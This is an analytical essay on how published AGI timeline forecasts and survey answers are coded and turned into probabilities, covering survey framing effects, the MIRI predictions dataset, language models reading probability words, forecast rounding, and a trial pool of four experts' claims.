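The largest differences in the AI survey come from the wording of the questions, not from the curve or the average. For all tasks, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities form put a 50% chance at 20 years. In the fixed-years form, the median respondent gave 20 years a 30% chance and reached 50% only at 40 years. The 10% point also doubles, from 5 years to 10. The researchers assigned the forms at random, so the two groups should have held the same beliefs.

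After fitting and averaging, even odds were 34 years away (2057) in the fixed-years form and 17 years away (2040) in the other. The published date of 2047 lies between them because the researchers gave the two forms equal weight, and they don't know which is more accurate. The fixed-years form also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

One possible cause is that the numbers in a question act as hints. A person who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that reasonable forecasts span that period and spread their probabilities across it. A person asked to supply the years gets no such hint. Nobody has tested this explanation on the survey's respondents.

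The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would remain, so full automation should come at about the same time. Yet the occupation date was more than 60 years later in all three rounds. Grace and colleagues consider several explanations:

- Only the task question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
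- People answered the occupation question after dating the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious.
- They may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks.
- Some may have answered about adoption, although the question said to ignore it.

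How to convert these answers depends on which explanation is right. If people expected wars or other disruptions, the task date is conditional and the occupation date is closer to a plain forecast. If the examples made people think harder, the occupation date may be the more considered one. If people misread the question, the occupation date should be discarded. The data can't show which explanation is right.

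There are smaller inconsistencies too. The aggregate forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years, three years longer than the forecast for *every* task. The survey also asked people how far their own area had come towards human level since they entered it. Extrapolating from their answers gave a median of 19 years to reach human level, compared with 24 for all tasks and 93 for all occupations.

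Readers rarely see that the two results disagree. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2024 preprint and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six reported only the task result and one reported both. He therefore prefers a single pooled figure, arguing that people given two numbers will quote the one that suits them. But the pooled figure, 2073, averages conflicting answers, and anyone who reads only the headline won't know that. It is better to publish the pooled curve with the two separate medians beside it.

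### Whether respondents hold a stable belief

All the methods above assume that each person has an arrival distribution in mind and that the three answers are points on it. The framing effects are a reason to doubt this, because someone with a settled distribution should give consistent answers whether asked for the chance at 20 years or the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist may consider expert opinion on this subject undefined or unstable.

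Respondents themselves gave reason for this doubt. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when such AI would arrive, and many of the others probably formed a view while answering. They also seem unaware of how much they disagree. When the researchers asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot", although the middle 70% of answers for when the chance would reach 50% ranged from 7 to 50 years.

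Although the wording of a question shifts the dates researchers give, different samples answer the same question similarly, and their answers respond to events. The median dates for all tasks differed by about three months between researchers who had published at the two conferences used in the earlier rounds and those from the newly added venues. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates moved earlier by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations.

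The survey is more useful for measuring change than for establishing a date. A fall from 2060 to 2047 on identical wording is evidence that researchers' expectations changed. The 2047 date is much weaker evidence of what they believe, and comparing it with a date that a company head gave in an interview mixes a difference of opinion with a difference in the question. Anyone who needs one distribution for the respondents should build it from all four combinations of question form and definition, because the spread between them is part of the uncertainty, and surveying more people would not reduce it.

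### A probability or a share of a panel

An early survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. As Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the experts had predicted how panelists would vote, not the chance of each scenario.

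The difference affects the numbers, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed with an example. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% will choose it anyway. The share the expert should expect is

$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 36\%$$

That is the best answer because the institute scores forecasts by squared error. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, 20%. On the same assumptions, an expert who answers 23% believes that rapid progress is only about 4% likely. An expert's answer equals their belief only if they expect the panel to be unanimous and right.

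Many respondents probably gave a plain probability anyway. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one experienced forecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions in unknown proportions. Asking for the "best match" also complicates the result, because a world with less progress than the slow scenario still counts as slow. Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious, with robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes, and might have raised everyone's expectations.

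The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that a question about the panel will have a definite answer in 2030, so it can use the question to score forecasters, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". It also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted that the rest of the report did not depend on the error. Scoring forecasters is a good reason to ask the panel question alongside a direct one, as titotal proposed, but not to ask it instead. A converter can't turn the 23% into a point on anyone's arrival curve without knowing how far each expert trusted the others.

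The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covered a later round of the panel that asked about AGI timelines. For the first time, the institute also repeated a question from the original 2025 round. If the wording stays the same, the change in answers between rounds can be informative even where the answers themselves are not.

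## The MIRI dataset: coding many published claims at once

Someone collecting published claims can't standardize their wording the way a survey team can. With dozens of claims, it is also impractical to study each speaker's wording as closely as the earlier sections did for Amodei or Hassabis. The usual solution is a coding scheme, a fixed set of rules that turns every statement into one or two numbers. Two groups have applied different schemes to the same collection of AI predictions, so we can see how much the results depend on the rules.

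### One date per prediction

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong read through these and reduced each to a single "median" date, using four rules:

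- If the speaker gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the speaker gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If the speaker dated only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date without correcting it. There were about as many of one as of the other, and few of either.

Armstrong added that he used only dates the speaker had given or the midpoint of a range. He would therefore presumably have recorded a year given with a 10% or 90% chance as a median. Every entry also needed a date, so the 95 entries exclude anyone who thinks AI is impossible.

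The rules didn't settle how to code phrases such as "within thirty years" or "during this century". Armstrong read extracts from the texts and decided case by case whether each phrase meant a range or an end-date. For a prediction made in 1970, "within thirty years" is coded as 1985 if it is a range and 2000 if it is an end-date.

The midpoint rule may have affected one of the paper's main findings. Armstrong and Sotala reported that predictions cluster 16 to 25 years ahead, with 21 of 62 "expert" predictions and 13 of 33 others in that band. The rule codes "within forty years" as 20 years, and it puts anything from "within 32 years" to "within 50 years" in the same band. Some of the cluster could therefore come from the coding. How much depends on how many such phrases Armstrong treated as ranges.

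He made his work easy to check by publishing the data in two versions, one without his medians. He invited others to set their criteria in advance, code the data themselves and report whether their dates matched his.

### Two bounds instead of one date

AI Impacts, the group behind the survey of AI authors, recoded the collection. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, researchers looked for up to two dates in each statement, a probable year and an improbable year. The probable year is the earliest year by which the speaker implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The improbable year is the latest year by which the speaker implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. A claim such as "in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while a claim that sets only an upper or lower bound gives just one of them.

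The researchers also edited the entries, removing survey summaries, duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, some data that looked biased, and statements that weren't about general AI. They added a few predictions they knew of. Together, these changes reduced the total from 95 to 65.

| | Armstrong's date, 95 entries | Armstrong's date, 65 entries | Probable year | Improbable year |
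|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |

A few extreme predictions dominate the means. Editing the entries did not change Armstrong's median of 2030, so the second scheme's later medians come from its rules, not the deletions.

The figures 2033 and 2037 describe different groups of speakers, so the typical predictor's median need not fall between them. Someone who said only "by 2050" counts towards the probable year, and someone who said only "not by 2080" towards the improbable year.

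### Three statements under both schemes

Suppose three people made these predictions in 2012:

| Statement | Armstrong's date | Probable year | Improbable year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will come in about 100 years" | 2112 | 2112 | 2112 |
| "AI will come within 100 years" | 2062 as a range, 2112 as an end-date | 2112 | none |
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | 2080 | none | 2080 |

The schemes agree on "in about 100 years". For "within 100 years", the midpoint rule gives a date 50 years earlier, although AI Impacts doubts that people who choose one phrase over the other mean such different dates. The recoding avoids this problem, but it assigns a probable year of 3000 to a person who says that AI will "obviously" exist before the year 3000, so anyone who averages that column will treat a confident believer as an extreme sceptic.

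"Not by 2080" is the hardest of the three for Armstrong's scheme. Its only date is 2080, and entering that as the median turns a denial into a forecast of even odds by that year. AI Impacts correctly records 2080 as a lower limit, meaning that AI is less likely than not by then, but this understates a flat "will not". If the speaker gave AI less than a 10% chance by 2080, a lognormal belief with a spread of 1 would put the median after 2257.

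The date in a bounding claim may come from someone other than the speaker. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020. If an interviewer asks whether there will be AI in 2060, this person says yes, and the dataset records a prediction of 2060. If the interviewer had asked about 2100, the dataset would record 2100, even though the person's belief is the same. AI Impacts therefore treats its curve of probable years as a limit, with the true curve of people's medians somewhere to the left of it.

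AI Impacts found that surveys gave medians on the order of a decade later than public statements by similar people, perhaps because people with surprising views are keener to publish them. The true gap may be larger, since the probable years are often later than the speakers' real medians.

### Treating a bound as a bound

Survival analysis, the source of the formula for a probability of never, also has a method for data of this kind. If a patient is still well when a study closes, any relapse must come after the closing date. If a yearly scan finds a tumour, the tumour appeared before the scan. Statisticians call such observations censored and use the known limit in the calculation instead of inventing an exact date.

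For AI predictions, the unknown quantity is each speaker's median date. Let $G(t)$ be the share of speakers whose median falls within $t$ years and $g(t)$ the corresponding density, which is the slope of $G$. (This curve describes how speakers differ from one another, not how unsure any one of them is.) A speaker who gives a median of $t_i$ years contributes $g(t_i)$. One who says "by year $u_j$" contributes $G(u_j)$, the chance that a speaker's median is that early or earlier. One who says "not by year $v_k$" contributes $1 - G(v_k)$. The best-fitting curve is the one that maximises the product of all the contributions, called the likelihood:

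$$L = \prod_i g(t_i) \times \prod_j G(u_j) \times \prod_k \left[1 - G(v_k)\right]$$

Take the three statements from 2012 and add two people who gave even odds by 2032 and by 2052. That makes three stated medians, at 20, 40 and 100 years, an upper limit of 100 years and a lower limit of 68. If $G$ is lognormal, the likelihood is

$$L = g(20)\,g(40)\,g(100) \times G(100) \times \left[1 - G(68)\right]$$

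A spreadsheet's solver finds the maximum at a median of 51 years and a spread of 0.70. On that curve, 83% of speakers have medians within 100 years and 34% have medians beyond 2080, so neither bounding claim is surprising. Five claims can't establish a spread, but fixing it at 1 moves the median by less than a year. The same five claims give these results under the different treatments:

| Treatment | Median of the five speakers |
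|---|---|
| Leave out both bounding claims | 2052 |
| Armstrong's rules, "within" as a range | 2062 |
| Censored fit | 2063 |
| AI Impacts' improbable year | 2066 |
| Armstrong's rules, "within" as an end-date | 2080 |
| AI Impacts' probable year | 2082 |

The midpoint rule treats "within 100 years" and "not by 2080" as exact dates. It comes within a year of the censored fit here only because the two errors happen to cancel. They wouldn't cancel in a collection with many "within" claims and few "not by" claims.

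Censoring also has a weakness, because it assumes that the limit doesn't depend on the speaker's belief. That is true when an interviewer picks the year. When speakers pick it themselves, their choice is evidence of what they believe, since someone with a median of 2035 is unlikely to volunteer "by 3000", and the censored fit doesn't use that information.

The method also needs varied claims. If the only data are ten people saying yes to "by 2060", any curve that lies entirely before 2060 fits perfectly. But censoring can include people who think AI will never arrive, since their median is later than any date. Armstrong's scheme had to leave them out, and a median without them will be too early.

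### Whether coders agree

The comparison between the two schemes measures the effect of the rules. It doesn't show whether two people applying the same rules would get the same dates. Testing that requires a second coder to work independently on the same entries.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found a serious mistake behind Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions. Their spreadsheet had no column for expertise, and they had apparently identified experts from a column recording how each person arrived at the prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". Exactly 62 rows had that entry, matching the number of experts in the paper. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were in both the expert and non-expert groups.

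Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the edited data by profession, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The groups are small, but their predictions no longer look alike. Grace could find the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

Small errors are common in hand coding. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions that Kokotajlo made in 2021 for the years 2022 to 2024. The yearly rows add up to 19 correct, 9 partly correct and 7 incorrect, but the printed totals are 8 partly correct and 6 incorrect.

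Intelligence researchers have used several readers to turn vague forecasts into numbers. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) applied this approach to fourteen political documents. For *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and asked experienced analysts what probability each report implied. They compared these figures with an internal prediction market, where officials bet on the same events. The market was more accurate (Lehner and Stastny, 2019, *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*). But a poor score for an inferred probability can't by itself show whether the report was wrong or the reader misunderstood it. AGI claims have the same problem, and nobody can score most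 of them yet.

### Language models as readers

Coding by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to test whether large language models can find the predictions in a text and assign numbers to probability words.

On the first task, models do well on average. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. They put the same questions, with 14 expressions of uncertainty, to ten models. Their main measure was the chance that an answer matched that of a randomly chosen participant. Individual people averaged 17.6%. GPT-4 scored 24.4% and Gemini 25.4%, close to the 27.6% for always giving the most common human answer. Seven of the ten models beat the average individual, though the smallest, Gemma (2B),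 scored only 8.1%.

Models score well partly because most of them repeatedly give the answer that is most common among people, whose own answers vary more. A model is therefore a reasonable source for the central value of "likely", but the spread should come from surveys of people. A converter who asked GPT-4 fifty times and used the histogram would be far too confident about what the speaker meant.

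A more serious problem for AGI claims is that a model's reading of a speaker's confidence depends on whether the statement is true. Belem and colleagues repeated the experiment with trivia, some of it false. The speaker's stated confidence was the same for true and false statements, but the six best models gave numbers 7 points lower on average for the false ones, while people's answers hardly changed. For "possible", the gap between true and false statements was 49.5 points.

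Statements about AGI in 2030 are neither true nor false yet, and the experiment didn't include forecasts. But if a model's training data favours early dates, it might interpret "possible by 2030" as a higher probability than "possible by 2060", even when the speakers are equally confident. One precaution is to replace the AGI claim with a neutral event before asking for the number, as in the sentence about Maria's boss.

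Having a model summarise interviews before coding them carries a similar risk, because the summary may lose the probability words that need converting. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines on two invented studies, both of which called their finding "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but that the study on vaccines and autism only "suggests" a "possible link".

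More recent models have the same strengths and some of the same faults. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 11 expressions to 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the right order but tended to give higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was again for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average combines some people who read the word as close to zero and others who read it as close to 50%.

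Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and in a separate query asked what number that phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time.

Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but increased the differences between models. It also caused some odd failures. For example, one small model rated "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing.

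These results concern models as readers, and human averages may not fit the words a model writes. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the numerical values people give to 115 expressions and used them to predict when a model's answers to test questions were correct. The values helped somewhat in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics.

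A safer design has the model find the phrase and takes the number from elsewhere. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, did this with hospital reports. A small model, Llama 3 8B, picked out each possible diagnosis and the certainty phrase attached to it. The researchers then represented each phrase by a beta distribution fitted to a survey of radiologists. The extraction agreed well with hand labels on about 150 X-ray reports and slightly less well on the more detailed CT reports. Wang and colleagues could also check how well the phrases matched outcomes, which isn't possible for AGI dates, because the CT scan usually showed whether the X-ray reading was right. Radiologists were overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly".

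### Finding the predictions in a text

Agreement is lower when the model has to decide what counts as a prediction. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to reproduce part of a study in which human readers had graded forecasts by the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. The readers had listed 14 predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's o1 model found ten of them and gave seven of those the same grade as the readers had. Two of the four it missed were about birth rates, and Spicer thinks the model merged the other two with similar claims about space.

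Repeated runs on the same article gave different lists of predictions. GPT-4o extracted 6 to 17, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable, and o1 extracted 12 to 17. If each prediction counts once in a pool, an author's weight could nearly triple from one run to the next. Weighting by author instead of by prediction prevents this.

When a language model codes the claims, its instructions matter as much as the choice of model. jonnyspicer's GitHub prompt for extracting AI predictions has the model turn "in 10 years" into a single year by adding ten to the date of the text. If the text gives no timeframe, the model must use its "best judgment" to assign one. The output has fields for the prediction and the year, and the prompt lists an added confidence field as an error. This works for deciding when to check a prediction, but it is worse than Armstrong's rules as input for an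 arrival distribution because it discards stated probabilities and adds dates that nobody gave. A better prompt would require the exact words, a lower and an upper limit where the text has them, and "none" where it doesn't.

### Which claims can be scored

Whether a claim can be graded after its deadline depends on its wording. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* reviews forecasts that people had made for 2025. Some were easy to grade. One forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, by the end of the year, and the best score Taylor cites is 37.2%. The programmer Victor Taelin predicted AGI by the end of 2025. Such a claim would usually be impossible to grade, but he defined AGI as a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does, so Taylor could mark the prediction false without settling what AGI is.

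Taylor rated Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" as "mostly false", noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Taylor rated this "false in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Someone who thinks Amodei meant lines could reach a different verdict from the same facts, because Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

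A verdict of true or false also suits claims stated as probabilities less well than flat predictions. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, and Taylor marked the prediction false. But someone who gives 60% expects to be wrong four times in ten. The squared error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$, somewhat worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of even odds. Only a long series of such forecasts would show whether McLau's probabilities are any good.

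Taylor also lists predictions for later years, filed under year headings. For ranges, the heading is usually the late end, whereas Armstrong's rule would take the middle:

| Speaker in 2025 | Event | Range given | Taylor's heading | Armstrong's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | strong AGI | 5–10 years | 2035 | 2032 |
| Ilya Sutskever | AI that learns as well as a person | 5–20 years | 2045 | 2037 |
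| Steven Byrnes | the next AI paradigm | 5–25 years | 2050 | 2040 |

The late end is the right year for grading, because nobody can mark Sutskever wrong before 2045, but using it for pooling would make all three look more sceptical than they are. The headings also group opposing claims together. Under 2026, Taylor lists both a prediction that AGI is coming that year, "more likely than not", and Bindu Reddy's statement that true AGI is "at least 18 months away". A program that read only the headings would record two forecasts of AGI in 2026, and if the year passed without AGI, it would mark Reddy's correct statement as wrong.

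## Forecast rounding and a trial pool: how much precision the claims support

Turning "likely" into 73% adds precision that the speaker never gave. Some critics doubt that such precision means anything even when forecasters supply it themselves. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on government intelligence, asked what separates a six-in-ten chance from a seven-in-ten chance beyond greater conviction. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) quote his question in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and answer it with data from a forecasting tournament.

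### What rounding cost the tournament forecasters

The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Its 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts, stated as percentages, on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

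They then divided the probability scale into coarser steps, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its step, and graded it again. Two steps correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three steps correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to the official lists of probability words. With three equal steps, for example, a forecast of 60% becomes 50%. If the event really has a 60% chance, the expected score worsens from 0.24 to 0.25. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the 0.1 change in the forecast.

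The table shows how much worse the average score became.

| Forecasters | Score before rounding | Seven official terms | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

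Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most accuracy from rounding. Their percentage losses were large partly because their errors were small to begin with. If someone gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, rounding to 7% multiplies the error score by about 12, though both forecasts are excellent. Rounding to the official terms lost less accuracy than rounding to seven equal steps because the official terms use narrower bands near 0% and 100%, where superforecasters made many of their best forecasts.

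Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of steps each person could use without a measurable loss. The average superforecaster needed about 11. People needed more steps if they were more accurate, answered more questions, worked in teams or had taken an hour of training. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for accuracy. But rounding slightly improved the typical score when people outside the top group gave a probability below about 14% or above about 86%.

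The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues report that their findings held across the time horizons in the data, but that rounding reduced accuracy less for distant events. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), a draft of the study with 764,448 forecasts, reports that rounding to three steps made scores 29% worse for forecasts made in the last 29 days, leaving out the easiest ones, and 6% worse for those made more than 83 days ahead. For superforecasters, the loss from rounding to the official terms fell from 115% to 1.3%. Some of the drop occurs because long-range forecasts had larger errors before any rounding, so the same added error is a smaller percentage. "Long-range" here means about three months, while most AGI claims look years ahead.

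### When numbers mislead

Asking people for numbers can also make them less accurate. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) asked 208 national security officials and 1,561 people recruited online 35 questions about foreign policy. Half answered in percentages and half with one of seven probability words. Answering in percentages made scores 14% worse among the officials and 11% worse among the online recruits.

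The people using percentages chose more extreme values. Officials who used percentages gave answers that were 26 points from 50% on average, compared with 19 points for officials who used words. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the loss in accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant in the better half of each sample. Training may help. Friedman (2025) reports in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that two minutes of it significantly improved national security officials' performance.

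The researchers had to turn the verbal answers into numbers to grade them, and the size of the measured effect depended on how they did it. When they used averages from an older survey of probability words, the penalty for percentages fell by more than half, from 14% to 6% among officials and from 11% to 4% online.

In *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis*, the economist Charles Manski (2019) argues more broadly that analysts routinely publish exact predictions based on unsupported assumptions and limited data, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". His earlier typology, in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011), includes "wishful extrapolation" and "media overreach". The same objection applies to fitting a lognormal to one stated date and reading off the chance for 2040, because nothing the speaker said supports the far end of the curve. In *The Lure of Incredible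 Certitude*, Manski (2020) examines researchers' incentives to report this way and concludes that they justify it only in limited contexts.

The rounding study shows that some people's exact probabilities contain information. It doesn't refute Manski, because his complaint is about exact results that come from assumptions. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, granted in an email to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real".

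One alternative to an exact figure is an imprecise probability, which gives a lower and an upper value. Instead of choosing one arrival curve, the converter keeps the whole set $\mathcal{F}$ of curves that fit the claim and reports the extremes at each date:

$$\underline{P}(t) = \min_{F \in \mathcal{F}} F(t) \qquad \overline{P}(t) = \max_{F \in \mathcal{F}} F(t)$$

Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, so the chance by the end of 2030 must be at least 50% and could be as high as 100%. If the set contains only lognormals with spreads from 0.37 to 1.1, the range narrows to 79–99%. Legg's statement alone supports a minimum of 50%, and the assumed family of curves raises that minimum by 29 points.

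For AGI claims, a single probability calculated from a range is useful only alongside that range. Friedman and colleagues make a good argument for calculating one: if a probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 45% and 55%, its expected value is 50%, which is all anyone needs for a single yes-or-no bet. But this assumes that someone can say how likely each value in the range is, and with AGI claims those weights would be another of the converter's assumptions.

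A range also shows how well supported a figure is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability that a judgement is true from the analyst's confidence in reaching it. A fair coin landing heads and AGI arriving by 2030 might both get 50%, but only the AGI figure could change with new information, perhaps as soon as next month.

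### How audiences treat precise forecasters

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the common worry that numbers make a guess look scientific and encourage rash decisions. They described risky operations, such as a hostage rescue, in either words or percentages. Among 199 military students, average support for the rescue was 5.3 out of 7 with words and 4.5 with numbers, and those who saw numbers were keener to wait for more information. Online participants were also more cautious with numbers. Among 208 officials, the overall difference in support was small and not statistically significant.

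Participants who saw percentages may have been more cautious because they received a slightly worse forecast, not because it was numerical. The researchers translated "likely" as 65% and "very likely" as 80%, both lower than the values readers usually give those words. A converter could cause a similar shift in either direction by choosing different percentages.

Numbers may also protect a forecaster's reputation. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, found that when an event described as unlikely happened, communicators who had used numbers, whether a single figure or a range, lost the least credibility. But when an unlikely event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said "unlikely" can get more credit than one who said "20%", because the word sounds more like advice.

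The forecasters in these experiments supplied their own numbers. If a newspaper converts Amodei's "possibly" into 40% and prints it as his forecast, he may get praise or blame for a figure he never chose.

### Why the tournament result does not transfer directly

A converter adds numerical detail to words, the reverse of what Friedman and colleagues did when they removed detail from numbers. The added detail can't recover the number that the words originally stood for. The Joint Chiefs had privately agreed on about a 30% chance of toppling Castro, which was described as a "fair chance", but the median reading of that phrase among Good Judgment's trainees was 60%. Reporting the trainees' figure more precisely, as 61.5%, would not have reduced the error.

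Invented detail can even make a forecast worse. Suppose a tournament forecast survives only as "more likely than not", and someone replaces it with a random number between 50% and 100%. Compared with using the midpoint of 75%, this adds the variance of the random number to the expected Brier score:

$$\frac{(1 - 0.5)^2}{12} \approx 0.021$$

That is about 14% of the tournament's average score of 0.153. A converter who uses a survey or scale will do better than one who picks a number at random, but only if the survey or scale is informative about this particular speaker.

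The volunteers also had reason to choose their numbers carefully, since they knew someone would grade them within months, and they could revise their forecasts as news came in. A company head answering an interviewer gets no score, and may never get one if people can't agree on what counts as AGI. The tournament results also don't show how much precision people can manage over five or ten years.

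*Long range subjective probability* provides some evidence about longer horizons, from tests of 5-, 10- and 25-year political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where expertise gave no advantage. Nobody knows yet whether forecasting AGI is more like forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons or changes to borders.

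The converter should still keep any number a speaker gives, because replacing Legg's 50% with "about as likely as not" could lose information and can't add any.

### Four claims in one pool

A trial with claims by Amodei, Hassabis, Legg and Kokotajlo shows how much the results depend on how each claim is read. The trial estimates the probability that each speaker's event happens by the end of 2030. It uses a narrow, a middle and a wide reading of each claim and weights the four speakers equally.

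Amodei's date coincides with his own deadline, so his probability depends only on the value assigned to "almost certainly". The readings take that value from the bottom of the US intelligence range and from the averages for British and Canadian analysts. For Hassabis, the narrow reading treats "two to three years" as a central 80% interval. The other two readings put his median in the middle of the range, with spreads of 0.5 and 1. Legg's readings use spreads of 0.37, 0.72 and 1.1. Kokotajlo's published curve needs no reading, because its median is December 2030.

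| Claim | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February 2025 | 95% | 89% | 84% |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | nearly 100% | 86% | 70% |
| Legg, December 2025 | 99% | 89% | 79% |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Average** | **86%** | **79%** | **71%** |

The average moves by 15 percentage points although nobody has changed their mind. Hassabis's range accounts for about seven of those points, Legg's date for five, and Amodei's wording for three.

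Even the 15 points depend on the assumed curves. Without the lognormals, the claims imply only 84% to 95% for Amodei, at least 50% for Hassabis (on the median reading) and for Legg, and 50% for Kokotajlo, so the average could be anywhere from 58.5% to 86%. The lognormals raise the lower end by about 12 points.

How much the readings matter also depends on the date. The next table repeats the exercise for 2028 and 2036, with Amodei's "possibly" read as 40% and Kokotajlo's figures taken from his own curve. In the last column, the reading can differ by speaker.

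| By the end of | All narrow | All middle | All wide | Lowest and highest mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 52% | 51% | 50% | 44–57% |
| 2030 | 86% | 79% | 71% | 71–86% |
| 2036 | 94% | 94% | 90% | 90–94% |

The 2028 averages are stable because two large changes cancel out. Moving from the narrow to the wide reading raises Hassabis's figure from 24% to 46% and lowers Legg's from 86% to 64%. A mix of readings can move the pool by 13 points, but someone who tested only the first three columns would think it was accurate to within a point or two.

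These averages also combine statements made over a span of 20 months. The events they predict range from Legg's minimal AGI to Amodei's AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners, so the pooled probability does not apply to any single event. Hassabis and Legg co-founded the same company, so their views are unlikely to be independent.

The table below starts from the middle reading and makes one change at a time.

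| Change | Average by end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Condition every curve on no arrival by early December 2026 | 77% |
| Count Hassabis and Legg as one entry | 76% |
| Use Amodei's February 2026 figures instead of his 2025 wording | 74–75% |
| Use the AI Futures Project's November 2026 range instead of Kokotajlo's January curve | 86–90% |
| Use Legg's full AGI instead of minimal AGI | 63–69% |
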